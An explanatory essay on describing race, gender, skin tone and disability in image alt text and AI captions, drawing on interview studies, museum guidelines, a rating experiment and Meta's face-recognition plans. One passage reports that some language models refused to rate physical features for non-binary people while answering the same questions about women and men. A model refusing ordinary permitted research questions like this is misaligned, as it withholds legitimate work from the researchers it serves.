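Adegbite, a Black product designer, argues that when alt text leaves out race, readers assume the default, which is usually white. Adegbite therefore asks writers to describe the race of the person in a picture, and the gender if possible. The article compares the effect of such omissions to that of the books in Adegbite's school library, which either described their characters as white or hinted at it. Adegbite read constantly as a child but didn't find a book with a Black main character until middle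 school, and until then had never realized that books could be about Black people.

Its examples are three photographs from the segregation era in the United States. In one, Elizabeth Eckford, one of the first nine Black students at an all-white school in Little Rock, Arkansas, walks ahead of a hostile crowd. Alt text that omits race describes a woman walking while another screams behind her, so a reader can't tell what the conflict is about. Adegbite's version identifies Eckford as Black and the crowd and the screaming woman as white.

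The second photograph shows Ruby Bridges, the first Black child at an all-white elementary school in New Orleans, walking down the school steps with three white US marshals. In the third, a Black man drinks from a fountain under segregation-era signs. Adegbite's improved text for this photograph includes the man's race and the wording of the signs. A captioner that couldn't use race words could still read out the signs, which would convey much of the picture's meaning.

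These examples strongly support mentioning race when it explains the picture, but they don't show that a dentist's portrait needs a race label. Adegbite relies on the argument about the white default to support that label, and that argument depends on what readers assume.

Another argument for a universal rule is that writers who mention race only when it seems relevant to them may mention it less often for white people, as the COCO caption writers did. A rule that covered everyone would prevent this if writers followed it for white people too. Adegbite's examples do so by labelling the crowd and the marshals.

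Six of Bennett and colleagues' participants already followed a looser version of the rule. Three mentioned their race, gender and disabilities in some of their image descriptions, and three others described themselves aloud before speaking at disability events. They saw this as part of basic access and as a way to challenge the assumption that people are white, cisgender and non-disabled unless someone says otherwise.

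### The case against a universal rule

Adegbite was writing for people who choose pictures and can find out who is in them. Someone who captions the photograph of Eckford knows her race from the historical record, but captioning software may have only the image. A rule that works well for a human writer could therefore make software guess the race of thousands of strangers, including people observers often misclassify.

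Labels can also distract from the reason for a picture, and people who have followed someone for years don't need to hear that person's race in every description. Aqua sometimes writes that they are a light-skinned Latinx person with dark brown curly hair, but leaves this out of most posts. Aqua says of one example, "The point is that I'm wearing this bracelet".

Marvelette feared that descriptions of race, gender and disability would embolden prejudiced blind readers, but she didn't think this justified keeping the information from blind people on principle. Sighted people can also discriminate based on what they see, and few would want to hide everyone's photographs to prevent it.

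Yvonne was more concerned about the people described. She thought that an expectation to include such details could pressure minorities to reveal more than they wanted. Readers often need the details because of racism and transphobia, and she thought it unfair to place the burden of disclosure on people who weren't responsible for either. The danger is greatest for trans people who have told only some people that they are trans. If software supplies the label, nobody has to disclose anything at first, but a trans man whose photo is captioned "a woman" may have to come out to correct it.

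## Describing appearance instead of identity

A caption can give more detail than "a person" without using a demographic label. It could mention dark skin, short hair and a suit, and leave readers to decide what these suggest about the person's race or gender. Hanley and colleagues think this respects both the people in photographs, who can still define themselves, and blind readers, who can choose whether to draw conclusions from appearance, as sighted people can. It also keeps those conclusions private. Someone may feel stigmatised if Facebook publishes a gender for them, but a reader's unspoken guess is less likely to hurt them.

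### The rules at two museums

Some museums already ask their writers to describe people this way. The most detailed rules are in *On Striving for Digital Inclusion*, the image description guidelines of the design museum Cooper Hewitt. Their wording on gender, race and skin tone was the same in August 2026 as when Hanley and colleagues quoted them in 2021. The table compares them with the 2021 rules of the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago (MCA), which called its section on race "in development".

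| Topic | Cooper Hewitt | MCA |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | "Light-skinned" or "dark-skinned" when clearly visible, or one of the five emoji skin tones | "Light-skinned" or "dark-skinned" when clearly visible and important to the content |
| Race and ethnicity | "Black" or "white" where skin tone is obvious; "Asian", "African" or "Latinx" where known and verified | "Black", "Latino" or "Asian" where obvious and known |
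| Gender | Described where clearly performed, verifiable or both; otherwise "person", "they" and visible features | "Person", unless gender matters to the content and is both evident and verifiable |

Cooper Hewitt's rule on race treats "black" and "white" as more specific words for skin tone. But a man from southern India may have very dark skin without being Black in the American sense. The rule therefore lets a writer infer race from skin tone, which was supposed to replace race in the description. The MCA's rule avoids this by requiring the writer to know the person's race.

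Cooper Hewitt's examples apply the rule on gender unevenly. In a drawing of a convertible, the museum calls the driver a man and the figure in a red bikini a woman, because gender is "clearly performed" and matters to the content. In a photograph of two people at an interactive exhibit, one in a halter top and the other with long hair, it leaves out gender because nobody knows how they identify. Yet it calls one child in a playground picture "a girl with darker skin" without explaining how the writer knew. A description on MCA Chicago's website leaves a child's gender open ("his or her back to the viewer") but calls the adult beside the child "a woman".

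Describing appearance also takes more words than using a label. Cooper Hewitt's long description of a saxophonist begins with "a medium-dark skinned man" and then describes his suit and tie. The museum limits short alt text to about fifteen words, and the short version, "A man plays a tenor saxophone", keeps the gender label but leaves out his skin tone and clothing.

Under Getty's *alt text*, a guide for its publications, writers should leave out both race and skin tone unless the surrounding text gives a compelling reason to include them. UTARMS's *Race and ethnicity* lets staff at the University of Toronto's archives guess someone's race if they explain the guess. In its sample description of a 1924 photograph of mathematicians, the group "appears to include" one Black man, "based on the archivist's assessment of skin colour and dress". The archives accept the risk of mistakes so that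 researchers can find such people. This wording would also suit a captioner, since it gives readers a label and makes clear that it is only an impression.

### What screen reader users preferred

Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users, and 24 thought concrete visual details were more appropriate than identity labels when the describer couldn't confirm how someone identified. The same number thought AI descriptions would be more respectful if they used such details. Two participants who ran groups for writing image descriptions suggested describing skin tone and hairstyle instead of race; clothing, accessories and hairstyle instead of gender; and equipment such as canes instead of disability.

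The interviewers asked participants how they wanted others to describe them. The answers are therefore better evidence of how people in photographs want to be described than of what blind readers want to hear about strangers.

A few non-binary and trans participants wanted describers to assume their gender correctly, because this would affirm it. "A person with long hair" may disappoint a trans woman who hopes strangers will see her as a woman. Two participants objected that appearance wording departs from ordinary speech and withholds information. They thought sighted describers should share any assumptions they had made about someone's identity. Since 24 of the 25 favoured appearance wording, at least one of these two must have favoured it despite the objection.

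Describing appearance instead of identity can lose information, as a sample caption from Bennett and colleagues shows. The caption describes someone on a walk as "a Black, disabled, non-binary person", and the researchers suggest "a person with darker skin" for a describer who doesn't know this. Readers could still infer the disability, because the rest of the caption mentions a cane. It also mentions a short mohawk, shorts and glasses, but nothing that would tell them the person is non-binary.

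### One photograph, four captions

Suppose a conference website shows a photo of a speaker at a lectern. The speaker has dark brown skin, short hair, a grey suit and small gold earrings. Most sighted visitors assume the speaker is a Black man, but she is Ivone, whose biography on the site calls her a Black Brazilian woman.

| Caption | What a blind visitor learns | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
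| "A person speaking at a lectern" | What Ivone is doing | The visitor may picture a white man |
| "A Black man speaking at a lectern" | How most sighted visitors see her | The gender is wrong, and the visitor can't tell that it was a guess |
| "A person with dark skin, short hair and a grey suit speaking at a lectern" | Some of the features that sighted visitors notice | The visitor may conclude that she is a man |
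| "Ivone, a Black Brazilian woman, speaking at a lectern" | Her name and how she identifies | The words may be out of date, or may reveal more than she wanted on this page |

Either the labelled caption or the appearance caption could lead a visitor to believe, wrongly, that Ivone is a man. But the appearance caption does not state this, so the visitor would know they had inferred it and might be quicker to drop the belief when they reached her biography.

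Ivone's own words correct the mistake, but they leave out her hair and suit. They also omit the fact that sighted people often take her for a man, which would help the visitor understand a story in her talk about being sent to the wrong toilets. Only a writer or system with access to her biography could use her wording.

A writer with that access could combine her words with a description of her appearance. The American Anthropological Association's *AAA Guidelines to Create Image Descriptions* do this for a portrait of Nell, "a white woman with short black hair", wearing thick-rimmed glasses and a bow tie. For writers who don't know the person, the association offers a version that describes Nell's light skin instead. But it keeps the name "Nell", which many readers will take for a woman's.

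The appearance caption for Ivone left out her earrings. If it had included them, more visitors might have pictured a woman. The caption would be accurate either way, but the choice of details could change the gender that visitors infer.

### Who picks the details

Hanley and colleagues make three objections to appearance wording. The first is that sighted people judge identity from many subtle cues, including some they couldn't put into words, while a captioner is likely to mention only a few obvious ones, such as clothes, hair and jewellery. The company no longer has to decide whether someone is a woman, but it still chooses which features to mention, and blind readers can draw their own conclusions only from those.

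The second objection is that readers may make too much of the few details they get. If a caption mentions only a "person" and "red nail polish", readers may treat the polish as proof of the person's gender, and the caption may reinforce the idea that nail polish is for women. Details also affect one another. Hanley and colleagues point out that "long hair" may suggest something different when a reader also hears "guitar".

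Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Each new detail changes the odds that a person is a woman:

new odds = old odds × (how common the detail is among women / how common it is among men)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the person in a photograph is a woman, and believes that long hair is four times as common among women as among men. After hearing "long hair", the reader should put the odds of a woman at 4 to 1, or 80%. Suppose the reader also believes that, among people with long hair, men are six times as likely as women to be holding a guitar in a photograph. After "long hair, guitar", the odds of a woman fall to 4 to 6, or 40%, so adding a true detail has changed the reader's best guess from a woman to a man.

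The third objection is that "observable" features depend on social categories. Hanley and colleagues argue that in a society where everyone had similar skin, people might have no reason to develop words for skin tone, eye shape or nose size. People notice these features partly because they already use them to sort one another into groups.

This is a good reason to doubt that a list of visible features is a neutral record of a picture, but it doesn't show that naming a feature is as presumptuous as naming a category. "Dark skin" may be prominent because of the history of race, yet it can be true of Ivone whatever race she claims. Cooper Hewitt doesn't claim that its method is neutral. Its guidelines acknowledge that physical features "inadvertently tend to indicate masculine or feminine characteristics", and its *Prioritizing Image Descriptions and Digital Equity* calls visual descriptions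 "inherently subjective".

### How strongly physical descriptions suggest gender

Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, tested how neutral such wording is. They collected 316 descriptions of physical features, such as "a chiseled jawline". Of these, 170 came from language models, 96 from six popular novels, and 50 from people who looked at portraits and listed the features that made them associate each person with a gender.

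The researchers then asked 304 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each feature. Each rater saw a given feature with only one of the three genders, so raters could not compare the genders directly. The researchers collected 14,706 ratings, or about 16 for each combination of feature and gender.

Raters associated 53% of the features (about 167) significantly more with one gender than with the others. Chance alone would produce about 16 such features at the usual 5% threshold. The other 47% aren't necessarily neutral, since 16 ratings could easily be too few to detect a small difference.

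The average ratings differed much less, because features that leaned towards women and towards men partly cancelled out.

| Source of the descriptions | Women | Men | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 4.71 | 4.25 | 4.07 |
| Novels | 4.24 | 4.38 | 3.76 |
| People looking at portraits | 4.20 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| All | 4.50 | 4.29 | 3.98 |

Wan and colleagues report that raters associated the features most with women overall. The table shows that this result comes from the language models' descriptions, since the averages for the other two sources were slightly higher for men.

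The source also affected how sharply the features separated women from men. Among the features that people had listed from portraits, a high rating for men usually went with a low rating for women (a correlation of −0.61, where −1 is perfect opposition), which is unsurprising because the researchers had asked for features that suggested a gender. Among the features from novels, the correlation was +0.27, so features rated likely for men tended to be rated likely for women too. The 53% figure therefore depends on the mix of sources, and the share in real captions could be higher or lower. The researchers also told the software that searched the novels to ignore clothes, so the results provide little evidence about words like "suit" or "dress".

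Few features were rated higher for non-binary people than for any other group, and raters agreed least about this group. Readers may often infer "man" or "woman" from a list of physical features, but they will rarely infer "non-binary", as with the person with the mohawk.

The experiment differs from reading a caption in important ways. Raters started with a gender and judged how likely a feature was, whereas a reader starts with the features and may infer a gender. Raters also saw each feature on its own, without other details a caption might include, such as a lectern or a guitar. They were a general sample of American adults, so the results may not hold for blind readers, some of whom have never seen facial features such as a jawline.

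### Language models and the same descriptions

Wan and colleagues put nearly the same question to 16 language models. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human ratings most closely, with an average correlation of 0.669, and GPT-OSS-20B matched them least closely, with 0.173. The models used the middle of the scale more than people did, so they tended to understate strong associations. They also matched the human ratings less well for men than for the other two groups, after adjusting for how well the raters agreed with each other.

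Some models declined to answer, mostly when asked about non-binary people. One replied that non-binary people "can have any eye shape, just like anyone else". The same is true of women and men, yet the models usually answered questions about them. The refusals came almost entirely from Gemini 3 Flash and from open models trained to follow instructions. Versions of the open models without that training rarely refused, so the training probably caused the difference.

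These models were given only text, so the test doesn't show which features a captioner would mention. Another analysis suggests that writers choose different features for women and men. Wan and colleagues trained a model to predict the human ratings, and its predictions correlated at 0.76 with ratings not used in training. They then applied it to physical descriptions from 100 works of fiction, mostly from before 1923, after removing words such as "his" and "her". The predicted ratings still leaned towards men for male characters and towards women for female characters. A captioner trained on human descriptions could reproduce this pattern, and its captions would then hint at gender even if its developers had removed every gendered word.

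Developers could use a similar model to check their captions for such hints, although Wan and colleagues warn against using theirs to infer the gender of real people.

Whether a caption should avoid hinting at gender depends on its purpose. If a company wants to keep gender out of its captions, as Facebook did when it barred "man" but allowed "beard", these results show that physical descriptions can still suggest it. If the company wants blind readers to have the same evidence as sighted people, a description that suggested nothing about gender would fail. A better test of whether captions provide that evidence would be to give them to blind readers, show the photographs to sighted viewers, and compare the impressions they form.

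### Skin tone

Skin tone and race give a reader different information, though writers often mention skin tone in place of race. The alt text for Transgender Media Portal's *Mahogany Rose*, a published portrait, describes "a Black and Indigenous person with medium skin". A reader who heard only "medium skin" wouldn't know that Mahogany is Black or Indigenous, and one who heard only "Black" might picture darker skin.

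A system that describes skin tone also needs a scale. The five emoji tones that Cooper Hewitt recommends derive from the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised to classify how skin reacts to sunlight. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-tone scale, which Google released in 2022, to represent a wider range of people. A longer scale can describe someone more closely, but it also makes it easier for software to choose a neighbouring tone by mistake. In Elobaid's test, some results were off by more than one step even on the Fitzpatrick scale.

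Kai, a participant in Bennett and colleagues' study, had trouble with both short and long skin-tone scales. None of the three or four darker emoji tones seemed to match her. Apple's Memoji, a user-designed cartoon portrait, let her adjust the shade and undertone, but she found it "a lot to choose from" as a blind person.

A finer scale wouldn't help readers who have never seen colour. Another participant, Hoang, asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone without colour perception. Such a reader may still know how people treat those with light or dark skin, and so understand the phrase mainly as a sign of social position. This makes it much closer to a racial label for them than for someone who can picture the colour.

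Exposure, shadows and the colour of a lamp can all change how skin looks in a photograph, which makes skin tone harder to judge. Software might give Ivone "medium" skin under bright stage lights and "dark" skin at dinner. Some cameras add to the problem, and Bennett and colleagues' participants mentioned photography's history of favouring lighter skin. Software could compare several photographs of the same person, but it would first have to recognise them, which raises the privacy problem that appearance wording was meant to avoid.

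A human writer can sometimes describe a person's skin tone even when the picture doesn't show it accurately. Cooper Hewitt's sample alt text for a painted portrait of Michelle Obama mentions "her medium-dark skin rendered in grayscale". Her skin is grey in the painting, so the writer probably relied on knowing what she looks like.

Some of Bennett and colleagues' participants of colour also worried that "light" and "dark" contribute to colourism, prejudice in favour of lighter skin, including among people of the same race. Captions that describe everyone's skin as lighter or darker could make that ranking more prominent, though the interviews can't show whether they do. More varied words might help. One participant, Marvelette, tells blind audiences that she has "caramel, Brown skin", because she has met white blind people who don't realise how many shades of brown there are. But participants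 had no suggestions for how to write richer skin descriptions of people the describer doesn't know.

Like race, skin tone can become a marked category if writers mention it only for people with darker skin. MCA Chicago's *Coyote Scavenger Hunt*, a page about a museum event, avoids this by describing "a light-skinned hand" holding a smartphone. The skin tone has no obvious bearing on the event, and a listener may only want to know what is on the screen. Under Getty's rule, the writer would have left out the skin tone.

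## Deciding case by case: relevance, self-description and control

The skin tone of a hand holding a phone may be clearly visible but not relevant enough to mention in the alt text. More accurate software and clearer definitions can help establish whether such a detail is true, but not whether to mention it.

### The wheelchair and the motorcade

Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair appears in two photographs. One illustrates a news story about broken lifts and shows her waiting at the bottom of some station steps. The picture would make little sense if its caption left out the wheelchair. The other photograph, on a chess club's website, shows her holding a trophy. Mentioning the wheelchair in that caption could suggest that she won a contest for disabled players.

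Bahram, the museum consultant, isn't necessarily interested in identifying disability, but thinks that knowing someone uses a wheelchair is "critical, in certain contexts". A rule against ever mentioning access technologies would also conflict with how many disabled people describe themselves. Hanley and colleagues note that most of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed mentioned theirs when describing pictures of themselves.

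Facebook's software described the photograph of President Kennedy's motorcade as "Ten people, car", which may have been accurate but left out what mattered. A higher confidence threshold could only have removed words from the description. Even a complete list of everything visible would have left out the main reason the picture is famous, which is that Kennedy was assassinated moments later.

The right details also depend on where the picture appears. A history lesson needs Kennedy's name and the date, while a website about classic cars may need only the Lincoln Continental. Hanley and colleagues add that the relationship between the reader, the uploader and the photographed person matters. A friend of the man at the bus stop may want to know that it's him and that he has a new coat, while a stranger may want to know what he looks like.

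### Using the page around the picture

Human writers can adjust a description to suit the page. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel (2024), in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, give the example of a photo of a woman crossing a street. On her own social media, a writer might include her name, Mari, and the city. On a dress shop's website, the writer might call her "a woman" and describe the fabric and pattern of her dress.

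They built an extension for the Chrome browser that tries to make such adjustments automatically. When a user clicks on a picture, the extension collects the page's title, address and text, along with any existing alt text. It then scores each piece of text:

relevance = 0.55 × proximity + 0.10 × layout + 0.35 × similarity

Proximity measures how close the text is to the picture. Layout gives slightly more weight to text beside the picture than to text above or below it. Similarity is CLIP's score for how well the words match the picture. GPT-4V then picks out phrases that refer to something visible and uses them to write a long description and a shortened version of it.

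This method could have trouble with the portrait of the hospital's first Black surgeon. The phrase "first Black surgeon" might score well if it appeared next to the picture, but the extension keeps only phrases for things a viewer can clearly see. "Black" would pass if the model treated race as visible, while "first" should not pass. The filter helps prevent invented details, but here it could remove the reason for showing the picture.

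Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel tested the extension with 12 blind and low-vision people who already used AI descriptions. The participants compared its context-aware descriptions with ones GPT-4V wrote from the picture alone. For six pictures chosen by the researchers, three of which showed people, they preferred the context-aware description 76% of the time. The table shows their average ratings out of 5.

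| Measure | Picture alone | With page context |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.48 | 4.13 |
| Relevance | 3.79 | 4.09 |
| Ease of imagining the picture | 3.33 | 4.08 |
| Plausibility | 3.27 | 3.75 |

Each participant then chose two more pictures. They preferred the context-aware description for 16 of these 24 pictures and the other description for five, although this time they knew which was which.

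None of these ratings concerned demographic detail, so the study doesn't show whether page context helps software decide when to mention gender or race. It does suggest that a name can be more useful than a gender word, since participants liked hearing "Billie Eilish" instead of "a woman". But a name is most useful to readers who recognise it. Similarly, two participants didn't know what "Grammy trophies" looked like and wanted the plainer description as well.

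The extension took names from the page and did not use face recognition. Because GPT-4V will not identify people, the extension replaced each name with a placeholder such as "person A" and restored the names afterwards. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel found no misplaced names in their 24 test pictures, but they warn that errors may occur in large groups. If a page mentions Maria and John and the picture shows two people, a model may have little except perceived gender to match the names with, so it could rely on gender even when the caption contains no gender word.

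One participant trusted the context-aware descriptions more because they repeated details from the page. The software had taken those details from there, so the repetition is weak evidence of accuracy. If an article wrongly called the man at the bus stop "she", the description might repeat the mistake, and a reader might think the photograph confirmed it.

*Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses another kind of context, drawn from questions that blind and low-vision people have asked about pictures. Descriptions written with this context were accurate in 70 of 92 cases, compared with 58 for descriptions written without it. In 14 cases, they answered the user's question in advance when the ordinary description did not. Labellers preferred them in 54.3% of comparisons, often because they focused on critical information, especially for food products. None of these figures measures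 demographic detail either.

Using page context benefits readers and requires no work from the photographed person or the uploader. However, the Chrome extension took 30 seconds to a minute to produce each description, and it sent information about the page to OpenAI, which could be a privacy problem for a family album. It also worked poorly on pages with little relevant text, such as a photographer's gallery or a business website with stock photos. Readers usually don't know the people in stock photos, and the page is unlikely to contain anything about them.

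### Using the photographed person's own words

People's own words are a better source for their gender or race than a guess from a photograph. Software could copy pronouns from a profile or use a description the uploader wrote. Hanley and colleagues also suggest using face recognition to identify people in a picture, then adding details they have shared elsewhere, such as in Facebook's gender field. The caption for the man at the bus stop would then include his name and the word "man", but if the software mistook him for someone else, it would give that person's details instead.

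Profile details may not answer the reader's question. Pronouns don't describe someone's appearance, and a profile that doesn't mention race can't supply a race label. People also write profiles for a particular audience. A trans man might list "he" on a profile that only his friends can see. If software copied that pronoun into the caption of a public photo of him posted by a colleague, it could reveal his gender to people he hadn't told.

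An uploader can describe a friend without face recognition and can ask the friend which words to use. This gives both the friend and the reader a better description, but it makes work for the uploader. It also depends on the uploader being careful, and people sometimes misgender others in image descriptions. An uploader can't realistically ask everyone in a photograph of a crowd.

Naming people only if they opt in to face recognition protects those who don't want it, but it leaves some people unnamed. If 40% of a site's users opted in, each deciding independently, a caption for a photograph of five users would name two of them on average, and the chance of naming all five would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The software would still have to call the others "a person" or guess at a label.

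Hanley and colleagues also worry about putting pressure on the people photographed. Someone might opt in only to avoid a wrong description, even if they liked neither option. Blind readers might then feel that they were forcing this choice on their friends.

Names are most useful to readers who already know the people in the picture, though a reader can't learn from a name that a friend has changed her hair colour. A stranger's name usually adds little to a reader's understanding of the picture unless the stranger is a public figure. It can also be more intrusive than the label "a woman", because a reader could use it to find out more about the person.

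### Face recognition at Meta since 2021

Face recognition was one of the features that participants in Facebook's early research requested most. Matt King, an accessibility specialist at the company, argued that if everyone else could see that a picture showed Donald Trump, he should be able to know that too. When Facebook dropped its opt-in naming in November 2021, it announced that it would delete the face data it had used to identify people. Automatic alt text would still recognise when a photo contained a person.

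Meta, Facebook's parent company, now offers blind people glasses with a camera and an AI assistant. Moon (2026), in *Meta is giving away 15,000 AI glasses*, reports a donation to an Irish sight-loss charity. The American Council of the Blind says in *Meta AI Glasses and ACB* that it is helping to distribute the glasses to blind US veterans and holds demonstrations with support from a Meta grant.

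Meta has also worked on a feature called Name Tag, which would identify people to the wearer of its smart glasses. *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses*, a blog post quoting The New York Times, describes an internal plan to release it first to attendees of a conference for the blind. Meta did not do so. The Independent's *Meta plans to roll out controversial software to its glasses* reports that Meta acknowledged "safety and privacy risks" in an internal memo.

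In June 2026, WIRED found code for the feature in the glasses' companion app. The feature did not appear to be switched on, according to *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026). *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code was on 50 million phones. Meta removed the code within days, according to *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026), a post for the digital rights group EFF.

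*Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said in July that the company was still exploring face identification. He said blind people most often asked to know which people they knew were in the room, and that they weren't asking for "a global central database of faces". Meta has a commercial interest in this claim, but Hanley and colleagues cite separate research in which blind people also wanted to identify people they knew in public places.

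Even if the glasses named only the wearer's friends, they would affect strangers, because the software would have to compare a stranger's face with the friends' faces to rule out a match. The stranger would remain unnamed but might never have agreed to the comparison. The wearer would still need another way to learn what the stranger looked like.

### Answering when the reader asks

Software can also give a brief description first and let the reader ask for more. Screen reader users told Facebook they wanted more information about photos from friends and family and less about others. Facebook's 2021 update therefore kept the default description short and added a panel with more detail. The panel listed the things in the photo, gave their rough positions and labelled each one "primary", "secondary" or "minor". It could include only the concepts Facebook allowed, so if Facebook still barred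 gender words, asking for more detail wouldn't reveal them.

Users' preference for more detail about friends doesn't necessarily apply to gender labels, since readers usually know a friend's gender already.

Conversational apps let users make more specific requests. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, lists getting a description of a person among users' goals. Its examples of the details they wanted are clothing, actions, expressions and emotions. These examples don't include gender or race, but users may still have asked about them.

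A prompt can also ask for demographic labels directly. One in *MHPR* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, asks for a person's gender, age group and ethnic characteristics. A sample caption of someone on a red carpet says "His gender is male, and he appears to be in his late twenties". The model presented the age as an impression and the gender as a fact, although it could have inferred both from the person's appearance.

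Giving labels only on request largely deals with the objection about salience, because a reader who asks about gender has decided that it matters. It also keeps the label off the public page and reduces the number of labels. If a model gets gender wrong 2% of the time, it would make 20,000 mistakes labelling a million pictures, but about 400 if readers asked about only 20,000 of them.

However, asking for a label doesn't make it more accurate or a person's identity more visible. A model could still tell a reader that the man at the bus stop is a woman, and he would have no chance to correct the mistake. It would be better to reply that most people would probably take the person for a woman, but that the picture can't show how they identify.

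The wording of a question can also influence the answer. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* compares models' responses to neutral prompts with their responses to prompts that mention a disability. One model described a flight attendant's rigid posture as a way of coping with limited vision. Another suggested that a woman in military uniform might depend on a cane, though none was visible. A reader who asks "Is she Latina?" might likewise get an answer based more on the question than on the picture.

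Answering on request also doesn't leave the whole choice to the reader, because developers decide which questions a model will answer and readers have to think of the question. Someone who hears "a doctor" and pictures a white man may see no reason to ask about the doctor's race. Blue, who didn't know he was arguing with a woman, might not have asked about the activist's gender either.

Readers also have to ask for information that sighted people get without asking. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's participants rarely opened the long descriptions, although four of them wanted a chat feature. Asking software may be less embarrassing than asking a person, but ordinary alt text can't answer questions, so a reader has to take the picture to another app. Participants said this often meant downloading the picture first, which was tedious and sometimes impossible with a screen reader.
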